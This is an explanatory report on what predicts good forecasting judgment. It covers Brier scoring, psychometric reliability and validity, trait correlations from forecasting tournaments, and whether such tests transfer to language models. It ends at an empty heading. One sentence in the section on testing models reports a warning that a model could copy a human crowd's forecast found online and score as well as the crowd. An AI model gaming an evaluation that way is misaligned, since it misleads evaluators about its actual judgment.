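# Which traits predict good judgment, and can they be measured in AI models?

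## What good judgment is and how it is scored

Good judgment is the ability to form accurate beliefs and make sound choices under uncertainty, as when a doctor reads an ambiguous scan or an investor prices a company. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly by examining errors such as overconfidence and the neglect of base rates (how often a kind of event happens in general). More recently, researchers have studied people who forecast political and economic events more accurately than others for years at a time, to learn what they have in common and whether a test could identify them in advance. Researchers now ask the same questions about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which will give a probability for almost any event on request.

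### Why forecasting became the yardstick

Most expert opinions are hard to mark right or wrong. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a typical policy prediction, that some outcome "might happen" if a government follows a certain path. Depending on context, "might" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, so almost no outcome counts against the prediction. An expert whose prediction fails can also say that the event nearly happened, or that it still will. A numerical probability with a deadline rules out most of these defences. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 such probabilities from 284 experts for a 2005 book. The experts were overconfident and had difficulty beating even simple statistical models. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, later won a forecasting tournament that the research arm of the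 US intelligence community started in 2011 using the same method.

One standard of judgment is accuracy about the world, which psychologists call correspondence. The other is coherence, which is whether a person's judgments fit with one another and with the rules of probability. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and a dry day 60% is incoherent whether or not it rains, because the chances add up to 130%. Judgments can also be coherent but inaccurate, as when a person in the Sahara gives rain a 99% chance and a dry day 1% every day, and is nearly always wrong. Coherence is easier to test in practice because a tester can check it without waiting for events.

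People picked for accuracy are also more coherent as a group, but many excellent forecasters fail a textbook probability problem, so a coherence test cannot simply stand in for a track record. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, gave laboratory problems to superforecasters (people in the tournament's top 2% for accuracy), ordinary forecasters and undergraduates. In one problem, 1% of the women at a screening have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. Participants had to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer, which is just under 8%. Among superforecasters, 40% came within a percentage point of the answer, compared with 18% of ordinary forecasters and 11% of undergraduates. On problems of this kind, superforecasters who missed the answer were generally about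 as far off as everyone else who missed it.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

Brier scores are calculated in two ways, and on yes-or-no questions one gives twice the score of the other. Suppose a forecaster says 75% and the event happens. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses a version for AI systems that gives a score of (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625, on a scale from 0 to 1. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) follows Brier's original and adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, including "no", which gives (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² =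 0.125, on a scale from 0 to 2. A score of 0.20 in a paper on the tournament can therefore describe the same accuracy on yes-or-no questions as a score of 0.10 in a paper on language models. The figures in the rest of this section use the 0 to 1 scale, where a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Squaring matters because it makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, the score to expect is

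p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the term (q − p)² depends on the report, and it is zero when q equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". Kolassa points out in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that the plain gap, without the square, is not proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 75% expects a gap of 0.375 if they report 75% and 0.25 if they report 100%.

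An average Brier score mixes several things, and a standard piece of algebra separates them:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

To compute the parts, sort the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency with which those events in fact happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall base rate, so it grows as a forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It belongs to the questions and no forecaster can change it. Kolassa works through 64 forecasts, of which 30 concerned events that happened:

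| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The calibration error is 0.012, the resolution 0.061 and the uncertainty 0.249, which gives a score of 0.199. Someone who answered all 64 questions with the base rate, 47%, would be perfectly calibrated, because 47% of the events happened. But their resolution would be zero, and their score would be 0.249, which is clearly worse.

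Paleka and colleagues make the same point with a papal conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about who will win. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others. This forecast is worse calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners won and the forecast implied one in ten. It still gets the better Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better). Calibration alone is a poor measure of judgment because it is easy to score well on it without being informative.

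Brier scores depend on the questions as well as the forecaster's skill. Lower scores are better, and rare events tend to produce low ones: always stating a correct base rate of 5% earns 0.0475 on average, while always saying 50% on coin-toss questions earns 0.25. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test made half of each. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the coin tosses scores 0.125, which is worse than the score of about 0.10 for someone with modest skill on the coin tosses and none on the rare events. Scores from different question sets are therefore not comparable. Even within one set, forecasters who choose their own questions can pick easy ones. Mellers and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling scores within each question, so that each forecaster was compared only with others who had answered it.

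The decomposition is also harder to interpret when a tournament mixes topics. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, observe that a base rate makes sense for daily rain but hardly for a list of coups, oil prices and elections. In such a list, the share of "yes" outcomes depends on whether a question is worded as, for example, "Will he stay in office?" or "Will he fall?". Rewording questions this way changes the figures for calibration and resolution (which they call discrimination) but not the total score. They correct for this by averaging over the possible relabellings. Without this correction, a calibration figure from a mixed tournament deserves less trust than the total score.

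When a question is about a quantity, such as next month's oil price, forecasters can give quantiles instead. These are values that they think the outcome has, say, a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. Each value receives a penalty that grows with its distance from the outcome. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) explains that the penalty grows faster on one side than the other so that honest quantiles again give the lowest expected penalty. For the 5% value, the penalty per unit of distance is nineteen times as large when the outcome falls below it as when the outcome falls above it.

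### How to tell whether a test is any good

A forecasting record takes months or years to build, so researchers look for short tests that predict it. The terms for evaluating these tests come from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, and a restaurant example can illustrate nearly all of them. Suppose the head chef has every applicant make an omelette, marks it out of 20, and hires them all. Six months later, the chef looks up how diners have rated each cook's dishes.

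The correlation between marks and ratings, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two rise and fall together. Its square, the variance explained, is the share of the differences in ratings that a straight-line prediction from the marks would account for. That share is 25% at r = .5 and 4% at r = .2, a common size in research on judgment. Even r = .2 helps somewhat with prediction. If both sets of numbers follow bell curves, a cook in the top half on the omelette is also in the top half with diners about 56 times in 100 at r = .2, and 67 times at r = .5. Lower Brier scores are better, so a test that picks out better forecasters correlates negatively with Brier scores.

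Reliability is how consistently a test ranks the same people across items or occasions. If a cook earns 17 on Monday and 9 on Thursday, the mark is mostly noise. A common estimate, Cronbach's alpha, is based on how well a test's items agree and normally falls between 0 and 1. In the tournament data, Mellers and colleagues found an alpha of .88 for Brier scores across questions, but only .11 for a three-question test of numeracy (skill with numbers and proportions). Between 86% and 93% of forecasters got each numeracy question right, so the questions were too easy to separate them.

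Low reliability limits how strongly two measures can correlate. The maximum is roughly the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of .11 and .88, it would be about .31 even if numeracy and forecasting skill were the same thing. A weak correlation therefore reflects the test's low reliability and provides hardly any evidence about numeracy.

Researchers sometimes correct for this by dividing a correlation by the square root of the reliability. In the 2017 study, Mellers and colleagues combined their laboratory measures into one score, which correlated .46 with superforecaster status in one survey and .60 in another. After correction, the correlations were .73 and .84 (the paper's discussion gives the latter as .82). They took this to suggest that good judgment may be more of a single thing than psychologists had supposed. The corrected figures call for some caution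 because they imply reliabilities of only about .40 and .51, and they describe a perfectly reliable test, which doesn't exist. The comparison group also included undergraduates, who differed from the forecasters in age and education as well as in judgment.

The form of a question also affects reliability. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Budescu and colleagues (2024) tested 36 forecasting questions in both probability and quantile formats with 1,147 participants. Quantile answers needed fewer questions to reach a suitable reliability, but people misunderstood that format more often.

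A test can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the trait its makers claim it measures. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways a test can fall short. It may cover too little of the trait, as when a cooking test that asks only for an omelette leaves out sauces, pastry and cooking for a full dining room. Or something irrelevant may affect the score, such as whether the applicant has used that brand of pan before. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), the evidence to look for is a pattern of correlations. In the cooking example, omelette scores should correlate with risotto scores but not with neat handwriting.

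Predictive validity is how well the marks predict the ratings six months later. A test can predict well for the wrong reasons. For example, punctual applicants might get higher marks because they get the good pan, and punctual people might also make dependable cooks. That might be good enough for hiring, but the chef should not use the test in a kitchen where all the pans are alike, because arriving early would no longer raise an applicant's marks.

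Incremental validity is how much a test improves prediction beyond the measures you already have. If a chef hiring cooks has each applicant's ratings from their last restaurant, an omelette test may add nothing, however well it predicts on its own. Two of Mellers and colleagues' hypotheses were about incremental validity. They asked whether intelligence, open-mindedness and political knowledge improve the prediction of accuracy after accounting for training and teamwork, and whether work habits improve it further after accounting for all of those.

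### When the test taker is a model

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if a given score means the same thing in both. If cooks used to induction lose three marks on a cooking test because the stove runs on gas, the difference between their scores and those of cooks used to gas partly reflects familiarity with the stove. The problem is greater when a machine built to make omelettes takes a test that asks for an omelette. It scores 20 out of 20 every time, but we can't infer from this whether it can make soup. The test works for people because those who make good omelettes have usually learned to cook other things too, a link that need not hold for the machine.

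The position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) applies this argument to language models. It recommends fitting the same statistical model, which links test items to the underlying trait, to human answers and to AI answers. If the fitted parameters differ significantly, the scores are not equivalent. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) formally requires such evidence of equivalence for any comparison of human and AI averages on the same trait. It also warns that models can reach the right answer by matching patterns in text, without the mental process the test assumes.

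Most questionnaires include reversed items, so a person who agrees with "I enjoy risk" should disagree with "I avoid risk". *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites correlations between forward and reversed scales of −.69 to −.82 in humans and +.61 to +.81 in language models. The models tend to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) attribute 81% to 90% of the differences among 56 models to that kind of tendency, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences among people.

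*GYROval* notes that Christian Welzel rejects strict invariance as a requirement, and that his well-known index of human values fails it across countries. His objection is fair as a case against demanding perfection, but it does little to defend a scale on which a correlation changes sign between groups.

Reliability must also be defined more broadly for models. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes that testers check whether a model's scores stay consistent across reworded prompts, different random seeds and software updates.

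Forecasting avoids much of this trouble. A Brier score compares a stated probability with whether the event happened, and it is calculated the same way whoever made the forecast. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) adds that no model can have memorised the answers to questions about future events. But the score does not show where the probability came from. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model that finds a human crowd's forecast online can copy it and score as well as the crowd.

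### What accuracy scores leave out

Many judgments, such as prison sentences and essay grades, have no correct answer that anyone can look up. For these, Mellers and colleagues use what they call silver standards, under which a good judge treats like cases alike and unlike cases differently. They describe an earlier study in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. In 13% of the repeats, the doctor's two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points, which shows that something was wrong even without any knowledge of the patients. A doctor who answered 50% every time would pass this consistency check, so the standard also requires different answers for different cases. The newsletter article *the forecasting proficiency test* describes another method, which is to score people on how well they predict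 other forecasters' forecasts. Where researchers can compare the two, this works almost as well as scoring against outcomes. They can't make that comparison for questions that will never have an answer, and the crowd may be confidently wrong.

When forecasters answer two questions with opposite conditions, only one answer can be scored, because only one condition can occur. For example, the tournament asked whether North Korea would carry out another nuclear test if a United Nations committee added names to its sanctions list, and whether it would do so if the committee added none. A diplomat deciding on sanctions cares about the difference between the two answers, but a forecaster could score very well and still be badly wrong about what sanctions do.

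Choices also depend on values. Two officials who agree that a flood has a 30% chance of happening can reasonably disagree about whether to evacuate the town. The Brier score also penalizes a false alarm and a missed flood equally when the forecasts were off by the same amount, although a mayor would weigh those errors differently.

The tournament's scores also did not measure forecasters' skill at noticing which questions mattered, because the sponsor wrote the list. An analyst can give accurate probabilities on elections for a year and never think to ask about a bank that is about to fail. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) conceded that research on measuring accuracy is well developed, but research on measuring the quality of questions is not.

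## Which traits went with accuracy in forecasting tournaments

Much of what psychologists know about the traits of good forecasters comes from a tournament sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The tournament ran from 2011 to 2015 and drew more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions, according to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016). The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock founded with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, was one of five university teams and won the tournament. Its forecasters took psychological tests before they started, so the researchers could later check which scores went with accuracy.

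### The Good Judgment Project and its superforecasters

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. The project recruited through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of tests. As a group they were far from typical, since 83% were men, 76% were US citizens and 64% had some postgraduate training, though they included a Brooklyn filmmaker, a retired pipe installer and a former ballroom dancer, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*.

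IARPA wrote the questions, such as whether the ratings agency Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt by the end of November 2011 and who would win Taiwan's presidential election. Questions stayed open for more than three months on average, and forecasters could revise their probabilities at any time. The project paid them $150 for the first year and $250 for the second regardless of accuracy, and rewarded accuracy only with a place on a leaderboard. The researchers also randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams.

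After the first year, the researchers took the five most accurate forecasters from each of twelve experimental conditions, roughly the top 2%. They called these 60 people superforecasters and put them in five teams of twelve. The group did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as it would have if first-year accuracy had been luck. In the first week of a question, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.25 (on the scale from 0 to 2), compared with 0.40 for ordinary teams with training in probability. In the last week, the scores were 0.07 and 0.16.

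Skill alone probably doesn't explain why superforecasters kept their lead, because the researchers changed their working conditions at the same time as they selected them. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) calls them "partly discovered and partly created". *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) cites correlations of .37 and .44 between forecasters' accuracy rankings in one season of the project and the next. With correlations of that size, a group chosen for its high rankings would normally lose more than half of its lead by the following year. The elite teams probably helped their members keep it. Superforecasters also put in far more work, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

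The project also ran prediction markets, in which forecasters trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Rankings by market earnings were less stable, with correlations of .25 and .18 between seasons. Even so, *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that markets and ordinary probability forecasts were equally good for identifying elite forecasters, and that small groups of elite forecasters did well under both methods.

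### Accuracy as a stable trait

Traits can predict accuracy only if accuracy is consistent enough to predict. In a 2015 study of individual differences, Mellers and colleagues analysed 743 people who forecast in both years of the tournament and made at least 30 predictions. They left out the superforecasters, but including them did not change the results. Participants answered an average of 121 of the 199 questions. Their mean Brier score was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who spreads probability evenly over the possible answers.

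The researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions had closed, when people had answered about 15 each. The gap between the two groups averaged more than half a standard deviation over the rest of the two years. People who did well on yes-or-no questions also tended to do well on questions with several possible answers, and the same held across regions of the world and across short and long questions. Together with the .88 reliability of Brier scores, these results are good evidence that some people are more skilled at forecasting than others.

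Reliability depends on how it is measured. Atanasov and Himmelstein studied 515 people who worked alone in one or more of the project's four seasons, and randomly split each person's questions into two halves. Accuracy on one half correlated .74 with accuracy on the other. That is higher than the correlations between seasons, which suggests that forecasters' relative skill or effort changes over time. A test taken at the start should therefore predict accuracy a month later better than accuracy years later.

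### What the tests asked

Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices measures fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on stored knowledge. Each item shows a pattern of shapes with one missing, and the test taker chooses the shape that completes it. In an easy item, every row might contain a circle, a square and a triangle, with one dot in each shape in the top row, two in the middle and three in the bottom. If the triangle is missing from the bottom row, the answer is a triangle with three dots. The project used a short form with 12 items.

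The Cognitive Reflection Test measures whether people check an answer that comes to mind quickly. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. The project gave this three-item test and a four-item extension. In one of the new items, people have to decide whether roses must be flowers if all flowers have petals and roses have petals. It does not follow, because things other than flowers might have petals too.

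There were also three numeracy questions. An example of this type of question is how many even numbers to expect in 1,000 rolls of a die.

The other psychological measures were questionnaires. Actively open-minded thinking is the tendency to look for evidence against one's own view and to revise the view when the evidence warrants it. To measure it, forecasters rated their agreement with seven statements on a scale from 1 to 7. One statement was that people should consider evidence that goes against their beliefs. The 11-item need-for-closure scale measures the desire for quick and definite answers, and includes a statement about disliking uncertain situations. Another question, based on an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, asked forecasters whether they were more like a hedgehog, who explains as much as possible with one big idea, or a fox, who knows many small things and improvises.

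Finally, forecasters took a true-or-false quiz on world affairs each year. One item stated that Armenia and Azerbaijan had formally settled their border dispute.

### Which scores went with accuracy

The table gives the correlations with Brier scores, which the researchers had standardized within each question. A negative correlation means that people who scored higher on the test tended to be more accurate forecasters. The last column divides each correlation by the maximum possible given the reliabilities of the test and the Brier scores.

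| Test | Reliability | Correlation with Brier score | Corrected for reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | .71 | −.23 | −.29 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | .55 | −.15 | −.22 |
| Extended reflection items | .70 | −.14 | −.18 |
| Numeracy | .11 | −.09 | −.29 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | .65 | −.10 | −.13 |
| Need for closure | .55 | .03 | .04 |
| Fox or hedgehog (higher = hedgehog) | not given | .09 | not available |
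| Political knowledge, year 1 | .53 | −.18 | −.26 |
| Political knowledge, year 2 | .64 | −.20 | −.27 |

Raven's matrices did best, but −.23 is still a modest correlation. At that level, a forecaster in the top half on Raven's would also be in the top half for accuracy only about 57 times in 100. Political knowledge did nearly as well. (The paper's text also gives a correlation of .59 between knowledge and accuracy, but its table of correlations shows that this is the correlation between the two knowledge quizzes.)

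The correlation for numeracy was only −.09, but the test was so unreliable that the correlation could not have exceeded about .31 in either direction. The observed figure is 29% of that maximum, and Raven's matrices also reached 29% of theirs. This doesn't show that numeracy matters as much as fluid intelligence, because dividing by such a small number magnifies chance errors. Allowing for sampling error alone, the corrected correlation could be anywhere from about −.06 to −.52, so numeracy could be almost irrelevant or could matter more than anything else in the table.

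Open-mindedness is less clearly linked to accuracy than its reputation suggests. Mellers and colleagues report that actively open-minded thinking was a significant predictor and the fox or hedgehog measure was not, but the correlations are nearly the same size (−.10 and .09). It is also somewhat unclear what the hedgehog figure measures. The paper describes a single question with a five-point answer, but the scores in its table run from 1.9 to 6, a range that one such answer cannot produce. Atanasov and Himmelstein mention that the project also used a ten-item version, so the figure may come from that.

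When they reanalysed all four seasons, they again found correlations of about the same size, −.10 for open-mindedness and .08 for hedgehogs. Tetlock's 2005 book on expert judgment reported a larger correlation, about .3, between being a fox and being well calibrated. Tetlock studied professional experts, and calibration is only one part of accuracy, so both results could be right. But popular accounts have overstated the evidence. David Epstein's *Range* stated that the project had set out to find the "foxiest forecasters", but it chose superforecasters on accuracy alone.

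In the same reanalysis, self-rated expertise had a correlation of .00 with accuracy, although people rated themselves very consistently (.97 between halves). Having an advanced degree was also essentially unrelated to accuracy (.01), and people who described themselves as more conscientious were slightly less accurate (.13).

### Traits compared with training, teamwork and work habits

Training in probability (−.17) and working in a team (−.30) also went with better Brier scores. Because the researchers assigned forecasters to these conditions at random, these correlations reflect causal effects, which the trait correlations might not. Work habits had the strongest link to accuracy. The number of forecasts per question, which measures how often people updated, correlated −.49 with Brier scores, and deliberation time correlated −.30. The number of questions answered was barely correlated with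 scores (.07).

Mellers and colleagues then combined the predictors in regressions, which find the weights that best fit the accuracy scores. The traits in this analysis were intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

| Predictors | Multiple correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | .31 | 10% |
| Training and teamwork | .34 | 12% |
| Updating and deliberation time | .54 | 29% |
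| Traits, training and teamwork | .45 | 20% |
| Training, teamwork and work habits | .58 | 34% |
| All of the above | .64 | 41% |

Adding traits to all the other predictors raised the variance explained from 34% to 41%. The researchers note that all of these figures would be smaller on new data, because they fitted the weights to the same scores they were predicting. Intelligence and knowledge made up almost all of the traits' contribution. In a regression that also included training and teamwork, intelligence and knowledge had clear independent effects (−.18 and −.15), but open-mindedness did not. Open-mindedness had a small effect (−.07) in a more complex model that also included work habits.

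The large correlation between updating and accuracy should be interpreted differently from the correlations for traits. Someone who revises a forecast a week before the deadline knows things that nobody knew when the question opened, which improves their average score. When the researchers used only each person's first forecast on a question, updating no longer correlated with accuracy, but the other predictors still correlated strongly. So frequent updaters did not start out with better judgments. They may have been more diligent or better at revising, but the correlation doesn't show which. A manager also can't use updating frequency to choose among applicants, since it can only be measured once people have started forecasting.

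Intelligence predicted accuracy less well as the tournament went on. Raven's scores correlated −.22 with Brier scores on the first 50 questions and −.10 on the last 50, a drop from about 5% of the variance to 1%. The difference was statistically significant, and cutoffs of 30 and 40 questions gave similar results. Mellers and colleagues had reasoned that a steady correlation would suggest that expertise requires high intelligence, while a weakening one would suggest that practice evens out differences in ability. The result fits the second explanation, since the forecasters had plenty of practice and regular feedback in the form of Brier scores. But it does not prove it, because the two sets of questions also differed in content, and accuracy on the last 50 may have been a noisier measure of skill, which would have lowered the correlation even if practice had no effect.

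### A second tournament, with volunteers and paid workers

In 2017, IARPA launched a follow-up, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which three research groups tried to combine human forecasts with statistical models. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) used data from two seasons of the competition. For the first season, in 2018, the organisers assigned 1,939 unpaid volunteers to the researchers' group. Of these, 559 made forecasts on a pool of 188 questions, and 326 made at least five forecasts. For the second season, in 2019, the researchers had 398 questions and 547 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

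The volunteers took a 106-item battery that included a six-item reflection test, a newer set of matrix puzzles, and a number series test, in which people work out the missing number in a sequence. It also included the Berlin Numeracy test, whose four questions on statistics and probability are much harder than the three the Good Judgment Project used. The paid workers took a 36-item version. The researchers reversed the accuracy score, so positive correlations now mean that people who scored higher on the tests were more accurate. The table uses their simplest measure of accuracy.

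| Measure | Volunteers | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Number series | .15 | .30 |
| Berlin Numeracy | .15 | .28 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | .20 | not given |
| Matrix puzzles | .15 | not given |
| Actively open-minded thinking | .15 | .00 |
| Political knowledge | .11 | .10 |
| Overconfidence on the knowledge quiz | −.15 | −.14 |
| Education | .13 | −.03 |

Tests of reasoning predicted accuracy in both groups, as they had in the Good Judgment Project. The numeracy test was reliable this time (.70 and .66) and its correlations were clearly above zero, so the weak result from the earlier tournament was probably due to the questions. In the reanalysis of the project's four seasons, a combined score from several reasoning tests, including Berlin Numeracy, correlated −.27 with Brier scores, and later test batteries have predicted accuracy better.

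The .00 correlation between open-mindedness and accuracy among the paid workers has the same weakness as the old numeracy result. The questionnaire's reliability in that group was only .24, compared with .64 among volunteers. Perhaps many of the paid workers clicked through the statements without much thought. A score that noisy is poor evidence that open-mindedness doesn't matter. However, the political knowledge quiz had an estimated reliability of zero among the paid workers, which should have ruled out any correlation with accuracy, but it still correlated .10. Cronbach's alpha relies on agreement between items, so it can underestimate the reliability of a quiz about unrelated facts. That is a reason to treat the ceiling of .31 for numeracy as approximate too.

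### When a track record overtakes the tests

Himmelstein and colleagues also examined how long tests remain useful once forecasters begin to build a record. They sorted the questions by when their answers became known. After every 10 questions in the first season, and every 20 in the second, they used what they knew about each forecaster so far to predict accuracy on a later set of questions. At the start, they had only test scores and basic facts such as age and education. By the time 20 questions had closed, past performance was the more important predictor in both seasons, and its advantage kept growing.

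"Past performance" included both how active and how accurate people had been. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts was the best single predictor until about 40 questions had closed, after which past accuracy became the best. The paid workers had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session, so they differed less in activity, and past accuracy was the best predictor for them from the start.

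The results depended on how past accuracy was calculated. Forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches, so a simple average makes late forecasters look more accurate than they are. The researchers' most elaborate method, which comes from the item response theory that test makers use to analyse exam questions, adjusts for timing and gives more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from bad ones. With 80 closed questions in the volunteer season, the model based on this method explained 57% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters, compared with 34% for the model based on a simple average.

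A stricter check is to predict accuracy on questions that weren't used to build the model. The next table gives the correlations between predicted and actual accuracy on those questions.

| Information used | Volunteers | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and background | .22 | .21 |
| Past record, simple average | .28 | .48 |
| Past record, adjusted method | .41 | .55 |
| Adjusted record plus tests | .39 | .54 |

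The tests added nothing once the researchers had a good track record for the forecasters. The volunteer model used a record from the first 60 questions to close, and the paid workers' model used 150 questions, so the comparison is not evidence against testing people who have no record.

Tests were also more useful for combining forecasts than these correlations suggest. An unweighted average of the volunteers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.271. Giving more weight to people with better predicted accuracy, based only on tests and background, lowered it to 0.239, almost the same as using the adjusted track record (0.238). The gains were much smaller among the paid workers, whose score fell from 0.339 without weights to 0.331 with the tests and 0.324 with the track record.

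### What a self-selected sample can and cannot show

These correlations are useful for choosing among people similar to the participants, but they give weaker support to claims about people in general. An organisation that recruits educated volunteers who enjoy forecasting can expect a reasoning test to help a little, though less than a few months of scored forecasts.

The Good Judgment Project's forecasters averaged 8.56 out of 12 on Raven's matrices, compared with 7.07 for a sample of first-year students at the University of Toronto. On the three-item reflection test they averaged 2.10, close to the 2.18 for students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When almost everyone in a sample is good at something, that ability varies less, which weakens its correlation with accuracy. If Raven's scores were one and a half times as spread out in the general population as among the forecasters,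 and the relationship were otherwise the same, the correlation of −.23 would become about −.33. Nobody knows the right figure, because it depends on how people who would never enter a tournament would have forecast.

Whether education predicted accuracy depended on the sample. It was the most important background predictor among the volunteers in 2018, but it did not predict accuracy among the paid workers in the other season, only 11% of whom had a bachelor's degree. Himmelstein and colleagues think this is probably because education varied too little among the paid workers.

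Self-selection can also distort correlations in ways that no simple formula corrects. Suppose people stay in a tournament for two years either because they find the questions easy or because they are very interested in world politics. The less able people who stay will then be unusually interested, and may make up for lower ability by reading more news and updating their forecasts more often. Ability would look less important in this group than it is among people in general.

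Even in a perfectly representative sample, a correlation would not show that a trait causes accuracy. Mellers and colleagues suggest that intelligent and knowledgeable forecasters may have enjoyed the task more and therefore worked harder at it, and that engagement could have increased people's political knowledge. In either case, a test might still identify good forecasters, but training people on matrix puzzles might not improve their forecasts.

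The questions were also almost all about politics and economics, with answers due within months. There is little evidence from other fields. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a study in which doctors who had worked on a clinical trial were no better at predicting its results than independent observers.

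## Short test batteries that predict forecasting skill

The tests used in the Good Judgment Project predicted forecasting skill only weakly. The best of them, Raven's matrices, had a correlation of −.23, and a newer battery has reached correlations about three times as large. Part of the improvement comes from better tests, but much of it probably comes from differences in who took them and which questions they had to forecast.

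### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

The Forecasting Research Institute, which includes Tetlock, developed the battery. A team led by Mark Himmelstein described it in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (2024). The test takes an hour and combines reasoning tasks, which a computer can mark immediately, with real forecasting questions, which take weeks to resolve. The team reports that the test explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on a wide variety of events. That is equivalent to a correlation of about .87.

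The forecasting questions are about quantities with a published history. One example from *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, is the 12-month change in US food prices as of May 2024. People answer each question with five quantiles. Errors in dollars and errors in percentages are not comparable, so the researchers divide each error by the standard deviation of the quantity's past values. If the standard deviation of past petrol prices is about 60 cents, a forecast that misses by 30 cents is off by about half a standard deviation.

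Other analyses from the same project suggest that the forecasting questions contribute more to the 75% than the reasoning tasks do, though the estimates are rough. The reasoning tasks alone had a correlation of about −.67 with forecast error in the main study, so they explain about 45% of the variance. The best evidence on the forecasting questions comes from *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, in which Zhu and colleagues used people's accuracy in three surveys to predict their accuracy in two others, and explained 66% of the variance. The two figures overlap because people who reason well also tend to forecast well. If both figures are comparable with the 75%, the reasoning tasks add only about nine percentage points to what the forecasting questions explain by themselves.

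The 66% is also close to the most that any test could explain on those questions. Accuracy on six quantile questions in the first survey correlated .58 with accuracy on six others in the last. The standard formula for doubling the length of a test, 2r / (1 + r), gives all twelve a reliability of about .73, so even a perfect measure of skill could explain only about 73% of the variance in scores. A figure of 75% therefore presumably depends on a longer set of questions or on a statistical correction for noise.

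Testers can avoid waiting for outcomes by scoring people against the average forecast of their peers. In *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, a study with 894 participants, these scores measured skill more efficiently than scores based on outcomes. One reason is that outcomes depend partly on luck. Someone who correctly gives an event a 90% chance will still get a bad score one time in ten, and a crowd's average can be closer to the right probability than the outcome is.

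Himmelstein's team also tested people who were already superforecasters. Two-thirds of them scored above the 75th percentile, so an agency that interviewed only the top quarter of applicants would turn away a third of superforecasters. The top 20% of all test takers forecast about as accurately as the superforecasters. That share is surprisingly large, since the original superforecasters were the top 2% of a highly educated group. Perhaps superforecasters had little chance on the test to use their other advantages, such as frequent updating and discussion with a strong team.

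### What the reasoning tasks ask

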